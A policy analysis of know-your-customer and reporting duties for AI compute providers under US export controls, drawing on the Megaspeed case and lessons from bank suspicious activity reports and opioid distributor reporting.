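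The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, is the most prominent example of these pressures, although much of it rests on allegations. Nvidia had to judge Megaspeed as a buyer, and Megaspeed had to judge the companies that rented from it. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), a Reuters article, gives a slower timeline, in which the company dates from 2015, took its present name in March 2023 and became an official Nvidia cloud partner that November.

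According to a joint statement by the US Justice and Commerce departments, US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export control violations. In June 2025 they inspected its Singapore site with local officials and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month. On November 23, 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List, along with several related companies and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Commerce cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users.

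The companies deny wrongdoing, and as of November 25 no authority had found that Megaspeed broke the export rules. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that Megaspeed had hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said it would contest it. China denies that Megaspeed helped Chinese customers get restricted chips. Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases.

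Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Three days earlier, the company had announced larger export control programs (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Lawmakers are also examining Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, who is suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. China denies that she is a spy, and Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage. Nobody has established that the relationship affected any decision about Megaspeed, but if it did, it would be a conflict of interest that a check inside the company might well miss.

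Even by Nvidia's own account, its decision to stop selling coincided with a government inspection, months after the US investigation had begun. Nvidia's own checks may have raised no concerns, or it may have had doubts and waited. Either way, the case is poor evidence for leaving the judgment to sellers, though one case can't show how often sellers judge correctly.

Megaspeed was in an even more awkward position as a provider because it depended on its customer's money. According to an unnamed source cited by AsiaOne, Apex prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia and took a claim on some of their assets as security. The source called such arrangements common. The Financial Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged its whole business to Apex. Renting to an Alibaba subsidiary was not in itself an export violation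 at the time, but a provider can hardly make an independent judgment about a customer that has financed its data centers and could claim them if the deal failed.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Commerce did not add the company to the Entity List until 17 months later. In between, another seller that checked the list would not have found Megaspeed on it. A government has to gather evidence that it can defend before it names a company, while a seller can act on a suspicion. Governments can also be slow to help each other. Singapore said in November that it had received only "limited" assistance from the United States in its investigation of AI chip deals, despite repeated requests.

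Agencies have an incentive to be cautious. An official who approves a customer that turns out to be a front may have to explain the decision to Congress. The Senate committee has already authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on December 17. An official who keeps an honest customer waiting rarely faces such scrutiny. A 1995 executive order gives agencies up to 90 days to settle a license application or send it to the president, half the length of the Singapore order. A provider that kept 1,000 chips idle for those 90 days would lose about $5.4 million, and the customer would probably have gone elsewhere.

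Trade diplomacy can have the opposite effect. Tan describes how the Trump administration used its power over export licenses as a bargaining tool, partly to secure Chinese rare earth minerals. In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China responded with sweeping limits on rare earth exports, and both sides then backed down. BIS suspended its rule for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the pause to January 10, 2027. Suppose the Virgin Islands company belongs half to a listed Chinese firm and half to a family in Singapore. Whether it counts as an affiliate of a listed company then depends on trade talks, and a provider can't learn from those whether the customer is dangerous.

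### Triggers that need no judgment

Some of these problems would go away if every provider had to report every customer that rented more than a set amount of computing power. The provider in Johor would report the Singapore order because 1,000 chips is over the limit. It would not need to judge the Virgin Islands company and could write "owner not established" on the form. Reporting an order also costs the provider less than refusing it, because the provider keeps the customer, and a customer who would face the same report everywhere has little reason to leave. An inspector could check compliance by comparing the contracts with the number of chips in the building.

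Choosing a numerical limit still requires judgment. The Singapore order exceeds the November limit on speed but would fall below Egan and Heim's limit on total computation, roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. Running at full speed for six months, 1,000 H200s could do about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, and in practice they would do less than half that. Tan suggests that BIS look closely only at license applications for clusters big enough to train a frontier model, and this order would presumably avoid close review under that test as well.

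Estimates of how many chips it takes to train a frontier model can also be wrong. The Wall Street Journal found that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was renting about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tan judges that this was enough to adjust an existing frontier model but orders of magnitude too little to train a new one. The gap looks smaller than that, because if the chips were B200s, they could do about 7 × 10^25 operations in a year at realistic efficiency, more than three times the common estimate for GPT-4. A limit based on Tan's reasoning would let through larger training runs than he seems to expect.

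A customer can avoid a reporting trigger by ordering 500 chips from each of two providers, so that both orders fall under the limit and neither provider reports anything. A lower limit would catch these orders but would also produce many more reports about ordinary companies, and banks' experience with over-reporting suggests that an agency can receive more reports than it can handle. A trigger also only moves the judgment from the provider to the agency, which still has to decide what to do about a customer whose owner is unknown.

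### Leaving the hard cases to the government

The other middle position is for providers to clear the customers who are easy to judge and refer the doubtful ones to an agency. A similar arrangement already works in aviation. Heim and colleagues note that airlines verify who their passengers are and deny boarding for violations that the rules specify. The airline therefore doesn't have to decide for itself which violations matter.

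In the Singapore example, the provider can't establish who owns the customer, so it refers the order to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS searches its records, asks Singapore who is behind the company and replies to the provider. If it finds that a Hangzhou group controls the company, it can apply its licensing policy. Ownership matters because, when BIS relaxed the rules on H200 sales to China in January, it kept a presumption of denial for sales to buyers in other countries whose parent company is in China.

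The arrangement breaks down most easily at the start, because the provider decides which cases are hard enough to refer. With $11 million at stake, the provider may decide that a signed declaration and a passport copy settle this case, and BIS never hears of it. A more nervous provider may refer every customer with a foreign shareholder for fear of liability. Later, if BIS refuses a customer without giving reasons, the provider turns the customer away but doesn't know what raised suspicion, and the same people can return a month later with a new company and a new director.

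Allison and Triolo proposed a variation in which AI developers would report large training runs to their own national governments, which would share selected information with one another. Cloud companies would only confirm that the customer had notified its government. This would suit the Singapore company in some ways, since Singapore can question the director and the United States can't easily do so. It would also avoid routinely sending foreign customers' details to Washington. But it depends on governments helping each other promptly, and Singapore's complaint about US assistance gives reason to doubt that they would.

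Combining the trigger with government decisions would fix the worst of these faults. A provider would send any order over the limit to the agency if it could not prove who owned the customer, however convincing the customer's declaration. The agency would also inspect a random sample of the orders that providers cleared themselves. The provider in Johor would then gain little by calling the case easy. Two orders of 500 chips would still get through unless the agency could compare smaller orders across providers. The agency would also have to answer within days, and Tan cites Government Accountability Office reviews that found BIS already stretched by its work on hardware exports.

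A correct answer can also go out of date. The Singapore company might be independent when BIS approves it in January and belong to a Hangzhou group by March. The provider is more likely to notice, because it would see payments come from a different account or engineers log in from somewhere new. Megaspeed's ownership changed in late 2023, when Alice Huang transferred her stake to another Singapore company, Swiftdata. Nvidia made Megaspeed a cloud partner that November.

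## What happens when firms do the checking and send reports to an agency?

For decades, American banks have checked their own customers and reported those that look suspicious to an agency that seldom replies. Drug distributors have a similar duty to report pharmacies that order suspicious amounts of controlled drugs. Banks file millions of reports, most of which seem to lead nowhere, while some of the distributors that supplied the opioid epidemic filed almost none. A reporting rule for compute providers could likewise produce too many reports or too few.

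### From an alert to a police file

A bank's software compares each customer's transactions with a set of rules and with the customer's usual behavior. Suppose a restaurant that normally deposits $3,000 a day in cash deposits $9,500 on four days in a row. The software raises an alert for possible structuring, because each day's cash is just under the $10,000 above which the bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR). An analyst reviews the alert and usually closes it after finding an ordinary explanation, such as the restaurant having catered a festival that week. If the analyst finds no explanation, an investigator goes through the account's history, and a senior employee or committee decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). After filing, the bank keeps watching the customer and files again if the pattern continues.

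According to *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, a bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money is illegal, that the customer is dodging the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank generally has 30 days to file and may not tell the customer. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, surveyed its members in 2024 and estimated that each SAR takes 21.41 hours. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, that is ten times FinCEN's estimate, which leaves out time spent reviewing alerts.

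A bank that files a suspicious activity report (SAR) doesn't have to stop the payment or close the account. Investigators sometimes prefer to watch an open account. But BuzzFeed News, which published leaked SARs in 2020 as the "FinCEN Files", described the lack of a requirement as a loophole, since banks can keep profiting from customers they have reported.

FinCEN puts each suspicious activity report (SAR) in a database that 464 federal, state and local agencies can search. Some federal agencies also copy the data into their own systems. According to the IRS, review teams in the 94 federal court districts go through SARs and assign leads. Somebody may therefore read a SAR and open a case, or it may sit in the database until an investigator searches for a name that appears in it. Much of the argument about whether SARs work is about which of these uses should count.

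### How many reports there are, and who uses them

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million currency transaction reports in the year to September 2025. Firms filed about 13,000 suspicious activity reports a day, twice as many as in 2019.

The most quoted figure on follow-up comes from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 large banks. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 SARs, or roughly one SAR for every 25 alerts. Banks that tracked police inquiries reported that a median of 4 percent of their SARs led to one, compared with an average of 0.44 percent of CTRs. If the 4 percent held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 600 led to a police inquiry. The banks employed more than 14,000 people on this work and spent about $2.4 billion.

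The group that ran the survey lobbies for lighter rules, and the 4 percent comes only from banks that record inquiries. The figure also misses any use the bank never hears about, such as when a detective takes an address from a SAR without contacting the bank. Officials who receive the reports give a somewhat better but still low estimate of their usefulness. National Law Review quotes a British think tank's study in which present and former heads of financial intelligence units, the foreign counterparts of FinCEN, said that 80 to 90 percent of reports were of no operational value to active investigations. These were impressions from interviews, and nobody checked them against case files.

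The evidence on cash reports is stronger because auditors could count who opened them. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) used FinCEN's access records for the roughly 167 million reports that firms filed from 2014 to 2023. Police had opened about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's portal. For 2023 alone, the auditors could also count searches in agencies' own systems. Counting both, police opened less than 3 percent of the ten years' reports that year. The audit left out intelligence agencies, so total use may be higher.

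For its 2020 audit, GAO surveyed 5,257 staff at six federal agencies, and about 57 percent replied. It estimated that 72 percent of staff who had run investigations between 2015 and 2018 had used bank reports in that work. This is compatible with the low figures above, because a detective could search the database for every new suspect and still never look at 95 percent of the reports in it.

Nobody knows how many convictions banks' reports lead to, because agencies mostly don't keep track. In 2021 Congress told the Justice Department to supply yearly statistics on how often the reports contributed to arrests and convictions. According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), none of the agencies the department asked had provided them. FinCEN therefore can't tell a bank which of its reports were useful, so the bank can't learn to file better ones. Compute providers would have the same problem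 if they reported to an agency that gave them no feedback.

### Why fear of fines produces more reports

The law penalizes banks for failing to file required reports but not for filing unnecessary ones. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it on TD Bank. A bank that is unsure about a customer can protect itself by filing a report, a practice known as defensive filing.

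*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how reports from firms can become useless. A bank handles a transfer that may or may not be money laundering. If the bank pays to monitor the transfer, it gets a signal that is right more often than wrong. It then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The police see only whether a report exists, and they can investigate reported transfers harder than unreported ones. If they prove that an unreported transfer was laundering, the bank pays a fine.

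Suppose one in 200 clean-looking transfers is laundering, and the police would uncover one in ten of those if the bank didn't report them. The bank then runs a one in 2,000 risk of a fine on each one it doesn't report. If a report costs $1,000 to file, not reporting is cheaper as long as the fine is below $2 million. Above that, the bank does better to report every transfer, including the clean-looking ones. The police can then no longer tell which transfers the bank found suspicious, and in the model they catch no more launderers than if it had reported nothing. This is worse than having no fines, because the monitoring and paperwork also cost money.

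Very low fines fail too, because the bank then saves money by not monitoring. The best fine lies in between, and Takáts concludes, counterintuitively, that it should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Police investigate more when the harm is greater, which already raises the bank's chance of being caught. Takáts also suggests a fine-free period for banks with good reporting records, and a fee for each report to discourage banks from reporting customers they don't really suspect. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole.

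American evidence gives the model some support, but it is limited. FinCEN's fines for missing suspicious activity reports (SARs) rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and the yearly growth in banks' SARs more than doubled after 2001, while money laundering prosecutions fell from their 1999 peak. But the FBI moved many agents from financial crime to terrorism after September 2001, which could explain the fall in prosecutions even if excessive reporting played no part.

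In Italy, however, inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after on-site inspections, using other banks as a control. The increase was larger when the inspectors followed up with some kind of action. Pressure may well improve reporting by banks that start out doing too little, which also fits the model. TD Bank was one of these, as the Justice Department found that it had left about 92 percent of its transaction volume unmonitored between 2018 and early 2024.

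The model's least realistic assumption is that the police see only whether a report exists. A real SAR includes a written account with names and dates, and a detective who looks up one name isn't hindered by a million reports about other people. Excess reports do the most damage when an agency relies on them to find suspects it has never heard of. An agency would be relying on compute providers' reports in this way if it wanted early warning of an unknown developer, so the crying-wolf problem may be worse for compute reports than for much of police work.

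AI will probably increase the number of reports. One specialist whom Thomson Reuters interviewed expects that AI agents will certainly lead to more SARs, though not necessarily better ones. Agencies can use the same tools to read them, but this helps only if the reports contain useful information.

### FinCEN's defense and its recent changes

FinCEN argues that the reports are valuable because investigators rely on them. IRS criminal investigators searched the data in 94 percent of their cases in fiscal 2025, and 88.6 percent of the cases they opened had at least one filing on the main subject. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with ties to bank reports. It linked reports to 38.8 percent of its active investigations into complex financial crime and 15.1 percent of those into international terrorism. About 90 percent of the 1,400 users who answered a survey said the data helped them find new leads.

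These numbers show that reports and investigations overlap, but not how much the reports contributed. Firms file more than 26 million SARs and CTRs a year, so many people who handle a lot of cash will have a filing on them whether or not it helped an investigation. The survey is also weak evidence. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit its usefulness, and GAO found that only 2 to 10 percent of users answered the surveys from 2018 to 2022.

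In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Anthony (2026) compares the year's total filings with an estimate of how many IRS criminal cases began with one. His 275 is slightly low because it covers only cases that began with a SAR, and the IRS (2026) figures imply about 308 for all types of filing. The IRS is also only one of hundreds of agencies that use the data. His better argument is that if most reports help only after the police already have a suspect, the police could get the same records with a warrant, and banks wouldn't need to report so many innocent people.

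A warrant for bank records is less useful when police don't know which of thousands of banks to ask. Warrants are a stronger alternative to mandatory reporting for compute, because few companies can host a large training run and an investigator with a suspect's name could ask all of them. Requiring these companies to keep good records might therefore provide much of the benefit of a reporting duty for known suspects, but it wouldn't reveal unknown ones.

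FinCEN's most convincing results come from a small program that helps recover stolen money. In fiscal 2025 the program handled 392 referrals involving $362.6 million. Foreign partners froze half of that, and $95.5 million went back to victims. The victims already knew they had been robbed and wanted a specific payment stopped, so the agency had little to work out before it acted.

FinCEN has begun to relax the rules for banks. In October 2025 it and the bank regulators told banks that they needn't file a SAR just because a transaction was close to $10,000, or document every decision not to file. FinCEN also postponed a rule requiring investment advisers to file SARs from January 2026 to 2028. In April 2026 it proposed new rules for banks' compliance programs. Morrison Foerster (2026) describes a shift from technical compliance toward effectiveness, with regulators concentrating on significant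 or systemic failures. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) adds that banks would put more of their effort into higher-risk customers and that FinCEN would have a larger role in supervising banks. The proposal moves in the direction Takáts recommended, since a bank with a sound program would have less to fear from a single missed report.

In March 2025 FinCEN ordered check cashers and similar businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200.

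### Drug distributors that reported too little

Under federal rules dating from 1971, companies that make or distribute controlled drugs must run a system for spotting suspicious orders and report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). These include orders of unusual size, frequency or pattern. As with SARs, the company judges what is suspicious.

McKesson, one of the largest drug distributors, handled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between 2008 and 2013, according to the Justice Department. It reported 16 of them as suspicious, all connected to one customer it had recently dropped. The company had paid $13.25 million in 2008 over similar failures, and in 2017 it agreed to pay $150 million, less than 0.1 percent of a year's revenue. A smaller distributor, Masters Pharmaceutical, had software that held unusual orders for review, but its staff often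 released or reduced them without telling the DEA. A federal appeals court upheld the loss of its license in 2017. The court also accepted the DEA's position that a distributor may not ship a suspicious order until it has resolved the suspicion, which is stricter than the rule for banks.

Other distributors sent the DEA long monthly lists of large purchases after they had shipped the drugs. In December 2007 the agency told the industry that these lists did not satisfy the reporting duty, because the companies had not identified which orders were suspicious. The same industry can therefore report too much or not at all, and either way a company avoids saying which customers it suspects.

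The DEA did little with the suspicious order reports it received. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the database of these reports at DEA headquarters covered only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. The others were supposed to report to DEA field offices, which did not add their reports to the database. An analyst in Washington could not use it to see that three distributors in different states had reported the same pharmacy. Distributors also reported their opioid sales to a separate DEA database, whether or not the sales looked suspicious, and the agency could have searched it for pharmacies buying far too much. The inspector general concluded that the DEA had been slow to respond to the epidemic and had not used its data or its strongest enforcement powers effectively.

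Congress required a central database in 2018, and the DEA opened it in October 2019. The DEA had also begun letting distributors look up how many competitors had recently sold a given drug to a pharmacy. The lookup does not name the competitors. A compute provider could use a similar lookup to learn that a customer ordering 500 chips had two other suppliers.

Banks and distributors faced similar rules, so they probably reported differently because their penalties and revenue differed. A large bank earns little from any one doubtful customer and can be fined a billion dollars. A distributor earned money on every order, and for years the worst it could expect was a settlement it could easily afford. Under the November rule, a compute provider with an $11 million customer looks more like the distributor.

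### Why most reports name innocent customers

Even an honest and careful provider will report mostly innocent customers if barred ones are rare. Suppose a provider has 50,000 customers, of whom 50 are barred. A check that catches 90 percent of the barred customers finds 45 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 49,950 others, it produces about 500 false reports, so about one report in twelve names a barred customer.

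| Situation | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 customers, 50 barred, 1% false alarms | 45 | 500 | 8% |
| Same, with 0.1% false alarms | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| Same, with 1% false alarms and an independent second check | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| 500 large customers, 10 barred, 1% false alarms | 9 | 5 | 65% |

Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent leaves about 50 false reports, so nearly half of all reports are correct. Catching every barred customer instead, with the false alarm rate still at 1 percent, would hardly help, because only 50 of 550 reports, or 9 percent, would be correct. An agency that wants better reports should therefore press providers to reduce false alarms first.

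A second check can remove most false alarms with little extra work, because it covers only the 545 customers flagged by the first. If it has the same error rates as the first, it leaves about 40 true reports and 5 false ones. Banks similarly have analysts and investigators dismiss most alerts before anyone files a report. The second check needs new information, such as ownership records or a conversation with the customer, because running the same name search twice would repeat the same mistakes.

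Name searches produce few true matches. Banks in the Bank Policy Institute survey reported a median true match rate of 0.00004 percent, or about one in 2.5 million, when they screened payments and accounts against the Treasury's sanctions lists. Some found no true customer matches. Searching every cloud account against the Entity List would probably also produce very few.

### Fewer customers to check

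Compute providers have an advantage over banks if a rule covers only large customers, because they would have far fewer customers to check. Perhaps a few hundred companies in the world rent enough compute to reach the November threshold. The last row of the table assumes 500 such customers, ten of them barred. Providers would then send 14 reports, about two in three of them correct, and an official could read them all in a week. The agency could even ask for a file on each of the 500 customers.

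With so few customers, misses matter more than false alarms. The 5 percent error rate that worried Heim and colleagues would produce about 25 false reports among 490 lawful customers, and an agency could clear those one by one. The assumption that checks catch 90 percent of barred customers is harder to defend, because a company that spends $17 million a year on chips can afford a good shell company. If the checks caught only half, five of the ten barred customers would get through, and the agency could not find them by reading the reports more carefully. For small accounts, which a scheme against hackers would have to cover, the arithmetic stays close to that of banking.

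The number of large customers will stay small only if the threshold rises as chips improve. Treasury set the $10,000 limit for cash reports in 1972 and has never adjusted it. GAO calculates that, had the limit risen with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and there would have been at least 90 percent fewer reports in each year since 2014. Inflation took half a century to shrink the limit's real value by a factor of seven. Better chips have cut the number needed to reach the November threshold by a similar factor in about four years, from 2,400 of the A100s that Nvidia introduced in 2020 to 330 of the B200s that it announced in 2024. But a higher threshold could miss more capable models, because developers need less computation each year to train a model of a given ability. This is one reason why Egan and Heim wanted the government to review their proposed threshold regularly.

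## How can government tell providers what to look for?

An agency can share what it knows about suspicious customers and still leave the check to the company. BIS and FinCEN have done this for decades, in forms ranging from general advice to an order about a single sale. A red flag is a published warning sign, and a typology describes a method that smugglers or launderers are known to use.

| Tool | What the company learns | Who receives it | Legal effect |
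|---|---|---|---|
| Red flag | A trait to watch for | Everyone | Duty to inquire before going ahead |
| Typology | How a known scheme works | Everyone, or all banks | None directly, but ignorance is harder to plead |
| Screening list | A name, sometimes only an address | Everyone | License requirement or extra steps for that party |
| Warning letter | A customer that BIS suspects | One company | Counts as a red flag |
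| "Is informed" letter | A product, customer or destination that needs a license | One company | Binds the company on receipt |

### Red flags

BIS publishes its "Know Your Customer" guidance as a supplement to the export regulations. A seller should look for red flags, ask about any it finds, and reconsider the whole deal in light of the answers. If doubts remain, it should drop the deal or give BIS the facts and wait. A seller that sees no red flag can generally take the customer's word, unless another rule requires a check. But it may not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to stop customers from discussing what the goods are for.

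The oldest red flags come from the trade in physical goods. BIS's examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer who offers cash for something that most buyers finance, and a customer who gives a freight company as the final address.

The list of red flags has grown with the chip controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports new flags in October 2023, and Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports eight more in December 2024. One of the eight concerns a new customer whose managers or lead engineers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. This is a useful sign because a barred company can change its name more easily than it can replace its engineers. Red Flag 29, on customers with listed owners, is part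 of the ownership rule that BIS suspended.

The Singapore company that wants 1,000 chips in Johor would raise a few of these flags, because it has no business history and may be evasive about who will use the model. The flags about packaging and shipping routes don't help, since nothing is shipped. The older flags also don't cover the evidence a provider is best placed to see, such as engineers who log in from Hangzhou.

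### How an ignored flag becomes knowledge

Red flags matter in court because officials may infer that a company knew the facts if it avoided learning them, and ignoring a red flag is good evidence of avoidance.

Suppose the provider in Johor notices that the Singapore company's only director sits on dozens of boards, and rents it the chips without asking who owns it. A year later the owner turns out to be a Hangzhou group. BIS can argue that the provider saw a warning sign and went ahead despite published instructions to inquire. It doesn't have to prove that any employee knew about the Hangzhou group. The civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction.

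Some companies know they are selling to a restricted customer. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since 2015. The orders came under another name, so searching the list for that name would have found nothing, but employees in China knew who the customer was. Their knowledge was the red flag, which is why BIS tells companies to train staff to report such information to their superiors.

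An agency can also give companies knowledge of a likely violation by announcing its own conclusion. In May 2025 BIS warned that certain Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series, had probably been made in violation of US rules. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes this as conferring BIS's own knowledge onto industry. A company that bought the chips after the warning would struggle to claim that it had no reason to suspect a violation. BIS can pass on an intelligence finding the same way without revealing the evidence, though companies then cannot test the finding.

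Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* points out that BIS did not issue its May 2025 guidance as regulations, yet what companies learn from it can trigger license requirements for goods that otherwise need none. This lets BIS warn companies quickly, but it also lets the agency change what they must do without first taking comments.

### The May 2025 guidance

Another May 2025 document was a policy statement on training AI models. According to Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, supplying chips to companies such as data center providers may require a license when they will train models "for or on behalf of" parties headquartered in China or another embargoed country. BIS was concerned about models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It added that it could put foreign companies on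 the Entity List for such work even if they had broken no US rule. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* compares this threat to a secondary sanction, which penalizes foreigners for dealings that US law doesn't otherwise reach. The threat gives operators in countries such as Malaysia a reason to read American guidance.

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued the same day, described how chips were reaching China illegally. Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted industry guidance on preventing diversion* lists the tactics it covered: transshipment through other countries, disguised end users and the misuse of data centers.

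The signs in the guidance are more concrete than the old ones. BIS told sellers to be wary of a customer that first ordered advanced chips after the controls began in October 2022, has little or no presence online, or uses a residential address. Another sign is a data center that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and floor space to run what it is buying. The recommended checks follow from these signs:

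- find out when the customer was incorporated, and look harder at companies formed after October 2022;
- trace its owners to see whether a parent company is in an embargoed country;
- obtain a signed statement of who will use the chips and for what;
- assess whether a data center really has the infrastructure to run more than 10 megawatts of servers.

The power check is the hardest to cheat because legal paperwork can't substitute for an electricity connection. It catches a buyer who plans to ship the chips elsewhere, but not a real data center that serves barred customers. The scale is also wrong for the newer rule. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 760 chips at the November threshold need only about one megawatt.

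Most of this advice helps a chip seller judge a data center. A data center that has to judge a renter can use the checks on ownership and incorporation, but it gets little help with logins, payments or changes in usage.

### What has changed since

BIS appears not to have withdrawn or rewritten the guidance, although it has changed the surrounding rules twice.

The first change cleared up a misunderstanding that BIS had helped to create. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025, had moved some older license requirements within the regulations. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* describes industry-wide confusion about whether the older requirements had lapsed too, which they had not. A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese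 companies had needed a license since November 2023. BIS also pointed companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations, and said that genuine data center operators could keep using the chips they had until further notice. BIS could have prevented a year of doubt with a paragraph in its 2025 announcement saying that the older requirements still applied.

Tracing a customer's owners was a recommended step in 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule made it mandatory. The May 2025 guidance is the obvious place for an operator to look for concrete steps. Above the threshold, the new rule also makes the policy statement on training largely redundant, because the customer's headquarters now matters whatever the model's purpose. The policy statement still applies below the threshold, so a provider that rents 300 chips to a developer it knows is working for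 Chinese military intelligence can't rely on the threshold.

The November rule seems to have left Red Flag 28 without any models to cover. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* added the flag in January 2025 for companies that provide IaaS to help train certain AI models for customers with headquarters or parents in listed destinations. It was the flag written most directly for compute providers, but it covered only models in control category 4E091, which the November rule removed, according to Morrison Foerster.

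### Lists and letters

A screening list means the provider doesn't have to judge whether a named company is dangerous. The government combines the main lists of the Commerce, State and Treasury departments in one free search tool. Besides the Entity List, BIS keeps an Unverified List of foreign companies whose legitimacy it could not confirm, and a match there is a red flag.

Lists go out of date quickly, though. Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, joined the Entity List in March 2023, but BIS took two more years to add six of its subsidiaries. Shell companies can make a list outdated even faster. In June 2024, BIS began listing some Hong Kong addresses without any company name because so many front companies had registered at them. These listings cover any company that uses the address, including new front companies and legitimate businesses.

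Letters can be faster and more precise. BIS (2024) set out how it tells companies and universities about risky parties that are not on the public lists. Some letters only warn that a particular customer may be diverting goods. The company still decides whether to go ahead, but it can't ignore the red flag. An "is informed" letter imposes a license requirement. BIS may give this notice orally and follow up in writing within two working days. In August 2022 it used such a letter to stop Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a license, six weeks before it published rules for all companies.

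A letter would settle the Singapore order, because the provider would know that this customer needs a license. It could not lose the order by being too cautious or win it by ignoring warning signs. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so the customer could try a provider in Indonesia the next day. Most letters also aren't public, and courts and Congress have little chance to notice if BIS stretches its powers, as critics say it did in the letter to Anthropic about its models.

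Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, FinCEN sends thousands of financial institutions a list of suspects, usually every two weeks, so the police don't have to guess which bank to ask. The list is confidential, and the suspects don't learn that they are on it. Each institution searches its records and replies within 14 days if it finds a match. A similar system for compute would be far smaller, because there are only a few dozen large providers to contact, but it would work only for names the government already had.

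### Key terms in banks' reports

FinCEN and BIS have also asked banks to look for export violations. Their first joint alert, in June 2022, described how Russian buyers got around the controls imposed after the invasion of Ukraine. The agencies asked banks to include the key term "FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS" in any suspicious activity report they filed because of the alert. In November 2023 the agencies added "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT" for evasion unrelated to Russia. BIS analysts can search for these terms and skip the millions of reports about other matters.

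FinCEN's analysis of the first year or so covered only 333 reports, involving nearly $1 billion in suspicious transactions. Many described companies in third countries that bought American goods, often electronics, apparently for Russian customers. The key term picked out fewer than one in 10,000 of the reports that banks filed. BIS officials said that roughly a third of the reports had given them new leads or helped existing cases. That is a much higher share than the median of 4 percent that large banks gave for police follow-up on all their reports. However, the two measures differ, and BIS chose what to count as a success.

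The alerts probably did better than ordinary reporting because the banks knew what the agency wanted and the agency could find their answers. Both conditions could hold for compute. A bank might notice that a Singapore company with no revenue had received $11 million from Hangzhou and sent it to a data center in Johor. The data center would never see that pattern. But alerts can't make up for the lack of a reporting requirement, and compute providers currently have none.

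### How much a sign tells

Most published warning signs also fit many lawful customers. In the earlier example of 500 large customers, ten of them barred, suppose that 80 percent of the barred customers and 40 percent of the others were formed after October 2022. These rates are guesses, but AI companies do tend to be young. Checking incorporation dates would then flag eight barred customers and 196 lawful ones, so only about one flag in 25 would be right. Suppose also that 60 percent of barred customers and 5 percent of lawful ones can't document who owns them. Checking ownership documents would flag six barred customers and about 25 lawful ones, so about one flag in five would be right.

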